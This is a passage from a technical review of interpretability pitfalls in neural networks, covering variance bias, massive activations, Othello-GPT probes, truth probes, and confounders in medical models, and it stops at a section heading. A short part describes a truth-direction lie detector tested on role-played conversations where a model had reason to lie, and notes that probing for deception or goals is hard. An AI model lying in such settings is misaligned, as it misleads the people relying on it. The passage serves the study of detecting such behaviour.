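Easy features take up more variance in some architectures and less in others, so analysts can't apply a single correction. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object. Colour was the easiest feature because one pixel is enough to identify it. It took up the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape took up the most in ResNets, which add shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block. The ResNets also learned colour first and shape last.

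When the researchers then reduced the answers to two per feature and added two more objects to the image, colour and texture occupied more variance than shape in ResNets too. Follow-up tests suggested that the extra objects caused most of this change. An analyst who found that shape occupied the most variance in a ResNet would struggle to tell whether the task, the shortcuts or the background was the cause.

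Training settings can also reverse the gap. Dropout switches off random units during training so that a network doesn't depend too much on any one of them. With moderate dropout and Adam, a popular training algorithm, the hard feature occupied slightly more variance than the easy one in fully trained networks. With plain gradient descent, the easy feature still occupied more. The reversal appeared only at the very end of training, after the networks had become good at the hard feature, and it did not appear in the transformers. Lampinen and colleagues therefore expect it to be less common in large models, which developers don't usually train to full convergence.

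These were all small networks trained on artificial tasks. Lampinen and colleagues also cite more realistic work by Fel and colleagues (2024) on ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Those networks also tended to learn simpler features earlier, but the simpler features tended to matter more to the networks' decisions, though complex features still played a part. Variance may therefore be a better guide to reliance in natural tasks than in an experiment designed to make two features equally important. The artificial experiments show that equally important features can differ tenfold in variance, but they don't show that such a large difference is typical.

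### Networks that look alike but compute different things

The gap in variance also affects representational similarity analysis (RSA). In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on both features with networks trained on only one. The networks trained on both scored as very similar to those trained on only the easy feature and very different from those trained on only the hard one. An analyst with only these scores might conclude that the networks trained on both had never learned the hard feature.

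The hard-only networks did not look particularly similar even to each other, although they had learned the same task. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. This may be because, as in the XOR example, two networks can compute the same nonlinear feature through different intermediate steps, and most of their variance may come from the steps they don't share. Networks that learn a linear feature can differ less, because the natural ways of representing it are all equivalent up to a linear transformation.

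Changing the distance measure doesn't solve the problem. The 2024 experiments gave similar results with cosine distance, which ignores the lengths of activations but still depends mostly on their largest components.

Lampinen and colleagues are especially concerned about neuroscience, where researchers often use the similarity between two people's brain activity as an upper limit on how well any model could match it. If people compute some things differently, researchers who use this limit count part of the computation as noise. A model could reach the limit and still lack something that everyone's brain computes. Whether brains have such gaps in variance is an open question.

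### What linear networks permit

These experiments cover particular training runs, but in *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe worked out every solution for a simpler network, ŷ = W₂W₁x, which has one hidden layer and no nonlinear step. Many pairs of W₁ and W₂ give the same minimal error, and for most of them the task barely constrains the hidden activations. For a task in which the network had to place items in a family tree, they found a perfect solution whose hidden activations formed a picture of an elephant, and the distances between items in that layer did not reflect the tree.

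If the network also keeps its hidden activations and output weights as small as possible, the training data fix the similarities between items, and those similarities do show the tree. A network needs such a solution to resist noise in its weights, but not to resist noise in its inputs or to perform well on new data.

A small example shows why. Suppose that a feature a, equal to +1 or −1, has its own output, which should be g·a. The network stores a as s·a and multiplies it by g/s. Noise in the output weight gets multiplied by the stored number, so it adds an error proportional to s². Noise in the input weight gets multiplied by g/s, so it adds an error proportional to g²/s². If we weight the two equally, the total is

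s² + g²/s²,

which is smallest when s² = g. The variance of the stored number is s², so a feature with twice the effect on its output gets twice the variance. In a network like this, ranking features by variance and by causal effect would give the same order.

The easy and hard features each determined one yes/no output, so by this reasoning they should have had similar variance. The tenfold gap suggests that ordinary training doesn't reliably reach such a solution. But the comparison is loose because Lampinen and colleagues trained nonlinear networks with a different error measure.

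Braun and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks that classified handwritten digits. Training from small initial weights produced activations that reflected the task. The researchers then altered one network until its activations for 1,024 images looked like a picture of two elephants, while its class predictions on the whole training set stayed the same. In a separate test, rescaling, duplicating or inserting neurons in the function-preserving ways described earlier made networks more sensitive to noise in the weights. This may be one reason why trained networks rarely have activations that look arbitrary.

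In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues give an even more extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which is a way to compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces numbers that someone without the key can't read. A system that computed this way could in principle rely completely on a variable that no practical probe would find. But the method is too slow for many practical uses, and nothing suggests that ordinary training produces it.

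### Huge coordinates in language models

In pretrained language models, a few coordinates can dominate the cosine similarity between activations. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied versions of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet with 768 coordinates per activation, all from 2018 or 2019. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed. In one late layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of the average similarity between random words.

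A coordinate with a large constant value would raise every similarity score without affecting which words look more alike. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the top coordinates, which they called "rogue dimensions", and checked how well the new similarity scores predicted the old ones. The new scores explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones when they removed one coordinate from XLNet's final layer, and 23% when they removed three from GPT-2's final layer.

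They then set each coordinate to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated similarity had very little effect. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, and in general zeroing a dominant coordinate often changed predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one. So the models did rely on these coordinates, but much less than you would expect from their variance.

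Many of the rogue dimensions responded to full stops or to the first position in the text. They also obscured information about word meaning in the final layers. Earlier researchers had found that similarities in those layers matched human judgements of word meaning poorly, and had concluded that the layers were specialised for the training task. When Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted each coordinate's mean and divided by its standard deviation, the final layers matched human judgements about as well as the middle ones, if not better.

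In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described a more extreme phenomenon in newer models. They use "activations" to mean single numbers, not whole vectors. In LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, two coordinates took enormous values at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, while a typical value was about 0.2. Sun and colleagues replaced these numbers, four at most, in the layer where they first appeared, then ran the rest of the model as normal. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

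| Change to the massive values | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The model relies on these values being large but doesn't use their small differences between texts, so the values work like a constant. The size of their causal effect depends on what the experimenter replaces them with, and zero is far outside their natural range.

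Such a constant can still dominate the variance if the analyst includes the tokens that carry it. For example, if a coordinate is 2,500 at one token in a hundred and zero elsewhere, its variance is about 62,000. Four thousand ordinary coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.5 have a combined variance of 1,000, so this coordinate accounts for more than 98% of the total. PCA would rank it first, though it would indicate little more than whether a token is the first one. If the analyst leaves out the tokens that carry it, its share drops to zero.

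Models differ greatly in how concentrated their variance is. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with huge values in their middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, only one or two principal components accounted for 50–90% of the variance in those layers. It found that in other models, including Llama-3-8B, it took hundreds of components at every depth to account for that much.

### What the huge coordinates do

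Recent work mostly connects massive activations with *attention sinks*, tokens to which many attention heads give most of their weight whatever the text. A head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how massive activations lead to sinks. A few early feed-forward blocks (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately) greatly amplify any token that lines up with a certain direction, and the amplified vector stays in the residual stream through the middle layers. When normalisation divides this vector by its size, the huge coordinates remain and nearly everything else shrinks towards zero, so different amplified tokens end up with almost the same vector. Attention heads can then learn to give their spare weight to that vector.

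Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single channel in the input to the amplifying block controls whether a token develops the huge values. This channel, whose position is fixed for each model, would be easy to overlook, even though it determines which tokens dominate the variance.

Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 million and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers. The huge values reappeared in that channel, which the paper takes as evidence that they have a function. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained in 2025 without the usual outliers, by replacing Adam with another training algorithm. Sun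 and colleagues had also found that models given extra learned parameters to serve as constants in attention didn't develop massive activations. Most plausibly, models benefit from having the constant but can store it without a huge coordinate.

*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied coordinates in the last layer that take extreme values on most inputs, not just on a few special tokens. These coordinates push the model towards predicting common words, and the remaining coordinates can outweigh them when a rarer word fits better. So not every outlier coordinate has the small effect that Timkey and van Schijndel measured in GPT-2 and XLNet.

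Probes for truth or grammar would not normally reveal massive activations, so in that sense they miss the main dimension of variation in some models. But massive activations carry hardly any information about what the text means, so missing them is much less serious than missing a variable like the hard feature, which accounted for little of the variance but determined half of the network's outputs.

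### Is "bias" the right word?

In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues raise the objection that "bias" may be the wrong word for differences in variance that accurately reflect the model's computation. Easy and hard features require different computations, and the differences in variance have real consequences, such as how strongly one must intervene to change an answer.

The objection is persuasive for the effect of complexity, because in the XOR example the variance that XOR fails to explain comes from intermediate steps that the network performs. It is much less persuasive for the effect of learning order. Networks trained on the same two features in a different order gave the same answers on test inputs, but the features' shares of the variance differed. The position at which a transformer has to report a feature is also little indication of how much the feature matters. These differences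 may reflect how a network came to compute a feature, but not how much the network relies on it.

Lampinen and colleagues reply that they are concerned with bias in the analyst's conclusions, whatever we call the pattern in the network. They compare this bias to searching under a streetlight. If strong signals are the easiest to find and interpret, a whole field may study them and neglect weaker signals that matter just as much. Causal tests help only partly, because researchers usually choose what to test from the signals they have already found.

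This seems right, and it can hold even if high-variance features aren't spurious. The easy feature did control one of the outputs, so an analyst who found only that feature would have a true but incomplete account. Treating every direction alike, regardless of variance, wouldn't help either. The network's last hidden layer had 64 units feeding only two outputs, so at least 62 of its dimensions had no effect on the outputs.

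## Have analysts probed along the wrong axis?

An analyst can probe for nearly the right variable but define it differently from how the network encodes it. The probe may then score badly, or score well on some inputs and fail on others, even though the activations contain the information. The clearest example is a small network that learned a board game.

### Othello-GPT in black and white

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from the list of squares played so far. They gave it neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random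 legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A second network, trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain the result.

To find out whether Othello-GPT tracked the board, Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty and trained probes to predict the label. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, only slightly better than the 27% or so they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but nonlinearly.

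They also tested whether the network used this information. They adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per test case from 2.72 to 0.12, so the information found by the nonlinear probe had a large causal effect on the network's predictions.

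### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for colour stayed at 75% or below.

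In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer network and found the same pattern. The table gives their probes' accuracy at each layer, and that of the nonlinear colour probes Li and colleagues trained on the original network.

| Layer | Linear, black or white | Linear, mine or yours | Nonlinear, black or white (Li and colleagues) |
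|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% | 95.4% |

Some simple algebra explains the gap. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then the colour c, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is

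c = m × t.

Suppose the activations carry m and t along separate directions. Colour then depends on whether m and t have the same sign, which a linear probe can't detect, as in the earlier example with a and b. Separate linear probes for black's turns and white's turns could each succeed, but they would point in opposite directions, because "mine" means black on black's turn and white on white's. If we trained a single probe on all turns, these opposite directions would cancel.

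We can also estimate how badly the colour probe should do. A game starts with four discs and usually lasts 60 moves, so on average about 46% of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square but assigned disc colours at random would score 46% plus half of 54%, or 73%. The linear colour probes in these papers scored about 75–80%. Information about t alone may have raised their scores a little, since the player who has just moved has also just flipped some discs and so tends to have slightly more of them on the board.

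A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication itself. When m and t are both +1 or −1,

m × t = |m + t| − 1,

and two ReLU units are enough to compute the absolute value. So the nonlinear probe could report colour almost perfectly even if the network never computed colour at all. Li and colleagues were right that the network tracks the board. But they had inferred that the representation was nonlinear from a failure that depended on their choice of labels.

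Hazineh and colleagues explain why a network would represent discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between the player's own, so the rules depend only on which discs belong to whom. If we swapped the colour of every disc and whose turn it was, the legal moves would be the same. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn and doesn't need the fixed colours that people use to picture the board.

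The attention heads support this explanation. Both groups found heads that attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves. In the network Hazineh and colleagues trained, nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers did this.

### What the new labels made possible

Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's representation of the board simply by adding linear directions to its activations. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added that square's "mine" direction at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per case, about the same as the 0.12 from the more complicated nonlinear method. Addition worked better for removing a disc, with 0.02 errors per case against 0.11.

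The relabelling made the network easier to understand but barely improved control over the colour of a disc. Its larger benefit was to allow further analysis. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can split a linear reading into the contributions of individual attention heads and neurons.

Probe accuracy was still a poor guide to where the network used the board. Hazineh and colleagues found that editing the network's representation of the board changed its predictions most in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had almost no effect, although probes were most accurate there. A one-layer network also represented the board linearly but didn't use that representation to choose moves.

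The new labels did not capture everything the network represents. Nanda and colleagues found that it represents which discs the latest move flipped, a variable they had not expected. Removing the direction that represents a disc as flipped changed the predicted moves to fit a board on which that disc had not flipped, cutting the average error from 1.69 to 0.49. Late in the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. It may also use shortcuts that don't require the whole board, which would make sense when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves.

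### Later tests of Othello-GPT

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After the mapping, the cosine similarity between models was mostly between 0.75 and 0.95. They consider this much stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probing results.

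This claim seems too strong. The compared models had trained on only 20,000 games, and about 27–38% of their top moves on random games were illegal. Two models could also have similar activations if both track where discs have been played but not who owns them. The method avoids choosing a label, so it can't show whether the shared representation uses colours or ownership.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the ownership labels help to explain individual neurons. It uses small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the ownership of every square, the latest move and the latest flips. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a specific pattern that makes a move legal, such as a line of discs along a diagonal.

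Switching off the neurons for one such pattern reduced the probability of the matching move by 0.057 on average when that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. This is decent evidence that the network uses ownership in roughly the way the trees describe. But the trees could not use colours, and over half of the layer's neurons didn't fit the rules well.

In October 2026, Garg repeated the original comparison on the released network, using 1,000 new random games. A linear probe scored 0.986 for mine or yours and 0.745 for black or white. With the same data, a nonlinear probe scored 0.985 for mine or yours and 0.892 for black or white. The training set had only about 4,700 positions per square, so these scores are lower bounds. The nonlinear probe's lower score for black or white fits the idea that it has to learn an extra multiplication, which takes more examples.

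Garg also computed a floor from a description of the moves that recorded who had placed each disc but ignored all later flips. The floor was 0.80 for colour, and the linear colour probe scored below it. When Garg gave a linear probe both this description and the activations, the activations added nothing for colour but 18 percentage points for ownership. The network therefore computes the flips, but a linear probe can read the result only when the discs are labelled by ownership rather than colour.

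### Truth and the word "not"

A similar problem arose when researchers tried to detect whether a language model treats a statement as true. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on the activations for true and false statements, none of which contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that the classifier failed on statements containing "not". They concluded that it had learned something that only correlated with truth in its training data.

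Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded with a more careful study of LLaMA-2 in *The Geometry of Truth*. They wrote simple statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and made a second version of each with "not". They also used Spanish translations and comparisons between numbers. To choose which activation to record, they swapped activations between prompts and checked which swaps changed the model's judgement of a statement. Based on the results, they recorded the activation at the full stop ending each statement.

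In most of the datasets, true and false statements separated along the first two principal components in the 13B and 70B models. Marks and Tegmark had deliberately kept other variation small, so this doesn't mean that truth dominates these models' activations in general. When they recorded activations at the last word instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes captured the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not.

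The direction also depended on the dataset. In the early layers of the 13B model, true and false statements about cities separated in opposite directions depending on whether they contained "not". In slightly later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents both truth and something like close association. Paris and France are closely associated both in "The city of Paris is in France", which is true, and in "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false.

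Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into an equation. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. They approximated each activation as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average for that topic and type of statement, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction whose meaning reverses with negation. People sometimes describe the second direction as showing whether a statement is negated, but that would be p alone. The product τp is +1 for true statements without "not" and false statements with it. In other words, it tells us whether the statement would be true if we deleted the "not".

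If the training data contain no negations, p is always +1 and the activation depends on τ(t_G + t_P). The probe therefore learns a mixture of the two directions. For a negated statement, the activation depends on τ(t_G − t_P) instead, and projecting it onto the learned mixture gives

τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still ranks true negated statements above false ones. If the two are equally long, it can't separate them, and if t_P is longer, it ranks the false ones higher. These three cases match the three arrangements that Marks and Tegmark saw at different depths. The probe's direction is the same in all three, and its accuracy on statements without "not" may be excellent in each.

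### How well two directions work

Bürger and colleagues tested their equation mainly on an 8B version of LLaMA 3. They left out one topic at a time and estimated the two directions from the others. On the omitted topic, t_G separated true from false statements almost perfectly, with or without "not". The direction t_P worked almost as well on plain statements but ranked false negated statements above true ones.

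They then subtracted the average for each topic and type of statement from the activations, averaged the results over many true or false statements, and ran PCA. The first two components closely matched t_G and t_P and accounted for over 60% of the remaining variance, but only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. So even on a dataset made up entirely of true and false statements, most of the variance came from something other than whether the statements were true.

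Adding German statements, or statements joined by "and" or "or", did not produce a clear third component. But Bürger and colleagues say only that truth has at least two dimensions. After they deleted both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, presumably by using features specific to that topic.

Bürger and colleagues' lie detector uses t_G and a separate direction for p that adjusts the threshold for negated statements. On new topics it was 93.9% accurate, no better than an ordinary linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements (94.6%). It did better than the ordinary probe, 93.8% to 79%, on role-played conversations in which the model sometimes had a reason to lie, such as when selling a house with termites. This is encouraging, but the role-play test had only 104 clear-cut replies, and they did not test whether altering the directions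 changed the model's output.

Marks and Tegmark ran such a test on statements about Spanish words. They shifted activations along a probe's direction and measured how far the model's judgement moved, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means it treated false statements exactly like true ones, or the reverse. For the 13B model, a probe built from the difference between the mean activations for true and false plain city statements scored 0.77 for making false statements seem true. An ordinary fitted probe scored only 0.13, although the two probes were about equally accurate on those statements. Adding the negated city statements to the training data raised the scores to 0.85 and 0.33.

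However, a direction learned from likely and unlikely text with no factual content scored 0.70 on the same test. Among the Spanish statements, the true ones were also far more probable as text, so the model may have been responding partly to probability. A direction can have a large causal effect on the output even if the analyst has mislabeled it.

### Truth probes since 2025

Garg also looked again at how well the published truth probes transfer between datasets. The table compares the probes' accuracy with that of a classifier given only the wording of the statements. Chance accuracy is 0.50.

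| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Spanish translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities without "not" | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the models represent something more general than wording. In both, the training data include statements and their opposites, so the probe can't rely on anything that reverses between them. In the last two rows, the training data include only one side, and some of the probes do worse than chance.

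The 13B result for number comparisons is especially clear. The probe got 93% of the new statements wrong, so reversing its answers would have made 93% of them right. It had apparently learned whether the first number was larger. When it is, "x is larger than y" is true and "x is smaller than y" is false.

Marks and Tegmark argued that larger models represent truth more abstractly. The results on number comparisons support this, since accuracy rose from 0.07 to 0.55 with the larger model. But accuracy on negated cities fell from 0.75 to 0.37, so a larger model doesn't necessarily remove the need for varied training data.

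Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer an explanation of why a model would learn to represent truth. In their training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones, so knowing whether the text so far was accurate helped to predict what came next. A one-layer transformer trained on this data first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false along a line. They report a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

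In real text, though, what comes next depends on more than accuracy. The "opposite day" experiment by Lampinen and colleagues reversed a factuality probe's output without adding "not" to any statement. This may be another case of a product, this time of truth and the role the model has been asked to play. If so, adding negated statements to the probe's training data fixes the problem for negation but not for other factors that nobody has thought to vary.

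### Days, numbers and the shape of a label

A label can also have the wrong shape. This can easily happen with numbers and dates, since we can label a number by its size or by its digits, and a weekday by its position in a list or in a cycle.

Suppose a network stores the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. Number them d = 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, so that each day has the coordinates

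(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).

An analyst who trains a linear probe to predict d gets an R² of only 0.66. The best such probe predicts 2 for Monday and 4 for Sunday, because the two days are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the list. The analyst might conclude that the network represents weekdays imprecisely. A probe that predicts the cosine and sine instead gets an R² of 1.

Treating the days as seven unordered classes avoids the bad score but doesn't reveal the circle. The points are the corners of a regular heptagon, and a straight line can separate any corner from the rest, so a linear classifier identifies every day perfectly. It would also do so for many other arrangements. To see the circle, the analyst has to compare the points' positions.

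The opposite mistake is possible when the label fits too easily. Suppose a network stores the numbers from 0 to 99 along a helix,

(n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)),

which rises steadily with n and completes a turn every ten numbers. A probe for n reads the first coordinate and scores perfectly. It gives no sign of the circle formed by the other two, which depends only on the last digit. With these units, the circle has about 0.1% of the variance, yet a network could rely on it entirely to work out the last digit of a sum. So a perfect magnitude probe doesn't show that a network represents numbers only as magnitudes.

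When Marks and Tegmark tested number comparisons, the top two components of the 7B model's representations reflected surface features, such as whether a statement contained the word "eighty", more than meaning. In the 13B model, the top two components separated true statements from false ones, though in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than".

### Why the first probes were still informative

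In both Othello and truth probing, the analyst's label was the variable the probe could read, multiplied by +1 or −1. The mismatch was visible only if that factor varied in the data. Turns alternate in Othello, so the factor varied and the linear colour probe failed immediately. The first truth datasets contained no negations, so the factor was constant and the probe looked accurate. A constant factor is more dangerous because the probe's score doesn't reveal the problem.

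As a result, the corrections came about differently. In Othello, a nonlinear probe could read nearly the whole board and a linear one could not, which was already a puzzle. The rules also suggested ownership as the natural description. For truth, somebody had to suspect that the classifier depended on sentence form and write new statements to test it. In both cases the researchers knew the correct answer for every input and had only a few plausible alternatives to try. Someone probing for deception or for a model's goals would usually have neither advantage.

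The first probes did all detect real information, however. The nonlinear colour probe recovered the board well enough for Li and colleagues to change the network's moves. Even the linear one presumably recognised most empty squares, since whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is. The truth direction learned without negations had the general truth direction as one of its two parts, and it correctly classified new statements of the same form.

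The missed variables were also at least partly familiar. Ownership, for example, is colour combined with whose turn it is, and anyone with the list of moves can calculate it. These cases are therefore good evidence that analysts can mistake the form of a representation or give a direction too general a name, but weaker evidence that probes overlook a network's main variable altogether. In each case, the analyst was already studying something closely related.

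## Which dominant variables turned up that nobody was looking for?

In the Othello and truth studies, the analysts' labels were closely related to what the networks encoded. Researchers working with medical models and brain recordings have also found dominant variables that were largely unrelated to the ones they were studying.

### Fragment length in an Alzheimer's detector

Blood contains short fragments of DNA, many of them from dying cells. Some of this DNA carries methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active, and earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to changes in methylation. The company Prima Mente trained its model, Pleiades, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA data, each representing one letter of DNA or one methyl group. The preprint introducing the model, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, emphasises methylation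 and reports that Pleiades detected Alzheimer's with high accuracy.

To build the detector, Prima Mente used blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the rest were similar in age and sex. The samples contained over 30 billion fragments, but the researchers kept only those from regions where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. A second network combined Pleiades's activations for the fragments into one vector per region, combined the region vectors into one vector per person, and predicted whether the person had Alzheimer's.

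*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes what the interpretability company Goodfire found when it examined the detector. Its researchers expected methylation to be the main signal. They first trained probes on Pleiades's last layer, which feeds the second network. The probes accurately predicted a fragment's methylation and length, but were less accurate for where in the genome it came from. The length result is not very surprising, because Pleiades reads DNA one letter at a time, so a fragment's length is little more than a count of tokens.

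The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same layer and used gradient attribution, which estimates each feature's contribution from how sensitive the output is to that feature. Nine SAE features accounted for most of the detector's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

Probing found fragment length because Goodfire had thought to label it, but the probes couldn't show that the detector relied on length more than on methylation.

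Length was therefore dominant by estimated causal effect. The estimate relies on gradients, which describe small changes around the current activations. A more direct test would be to remove the nine features and measure how much worse the detector became. The features may also carry something besides length, since correlation alone doesn't rule that out. Length was also prominent in the variance. When Goodfire plotted the fragments on three principal components, they formed a U-shaped curve ordered by length, though this doesn't establish that length accounted for the largest share of the variance.

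### Does fragment length indicate disease?

A detector can rely on a variable that has nothing to do with the disease. To test whether fragment length was useful on its own, Goodfire built a much simpler classifier without Pleiades. The researchers calculated seven statistics about length, such as the mean and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90% of 100 random resamplings of the training data, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

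They tested this classifier on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA, and built others the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measurements | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
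|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals for length and methylation overlap from 0.56 to 0.79, so the two could be equally useful. The overlap doesn't prove that they are, and because both classifiers were tested on the same people, an interval for the difference between their scores would be more informative. But 25 people is a very small sample. If 12 of them were patients, moving one patient from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUROC by 0.08, more than the apparent gain from adding methylation to length.

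Goodfire warns that length may be predictive because it correlates with a confounder rather than because it reflects the disease. For instance, handling patients' blood differently from other people's might change the fragments. To guard against such problems, the researchers replaced each person's measurements with their ranks across regions. Lengthening all of a person's fragments by the same amount would not change these ranks, but a difference in handling that affected some regions more than others still could.

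The classifier scored 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62) on a Parkinson's dataset. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the classifier detects Alzheimer's specifically, not neurodegeneration in general. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if the classifier were detecting an artefact that the two Alzheimer's cohorts share and the Parkinson's data lack.

It is therefore unclear whether fragment length is signal or nuisance. The evidence also comes from the companies involved. Goodfire describes the work as an early proof of concept and says validation in larger cohorts is underway. The abstract of a later paper on the model, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, mentions tasks involving DNA from blood but no Alzheimer's result. The finding that the detector relies on fragment length is better supported than the proposed biomarker, because it would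 hold even if length turned out to be an artefact.

### Hospitals in images of tissue

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue on glass slides. Hospitals cut, stain and scan these slices slightly differently, which leaves visible differences in the images. Developers now train large general-purpose networks, called pathology foundation models, on images from many hospitals, then fit small classifiers to the networks' activations for particular diagnoses. One might expect such varied training to make the activations insensitive to which hospital a slide came from.

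In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024), Kömen, Dippel and colleagues tested nine of these models. They cut slides into small patches and trained probes to predict each patch's source. On lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals, the probes were almost always right. On lung-tumour slides from five sources, their accuracy exceeded 90% for most models, compared with 20% by chance. The test patients' slides had not appeared in training, so the probes couldn't succeed by recognising individual slides.

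These scores measure only decodability, so Kömen and colleagues also ran PCA on the lung patches. In two models, Phikon and UNI, the first ten components identified the source almost as well as the full activations did. Two other models needed 20 to 30. Many of the highest-variance components separated the sources well, but no single component held all the information. The source clearly accounted for a large part of the variance, though this analysis doesn't measure its total share or compare it with that of tumour status.

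The distances between patches also varied with hospital. The researchers picked one tumour patch at random and measured its distance to other patches in four models. Tumour patches from the other hospital were about as far away as normal patches from the first patch's hospital. Grouping these patches by similarity could therefore easily sort them by hospital instead of diagnosis.

### Comparing the hospital with the tissue

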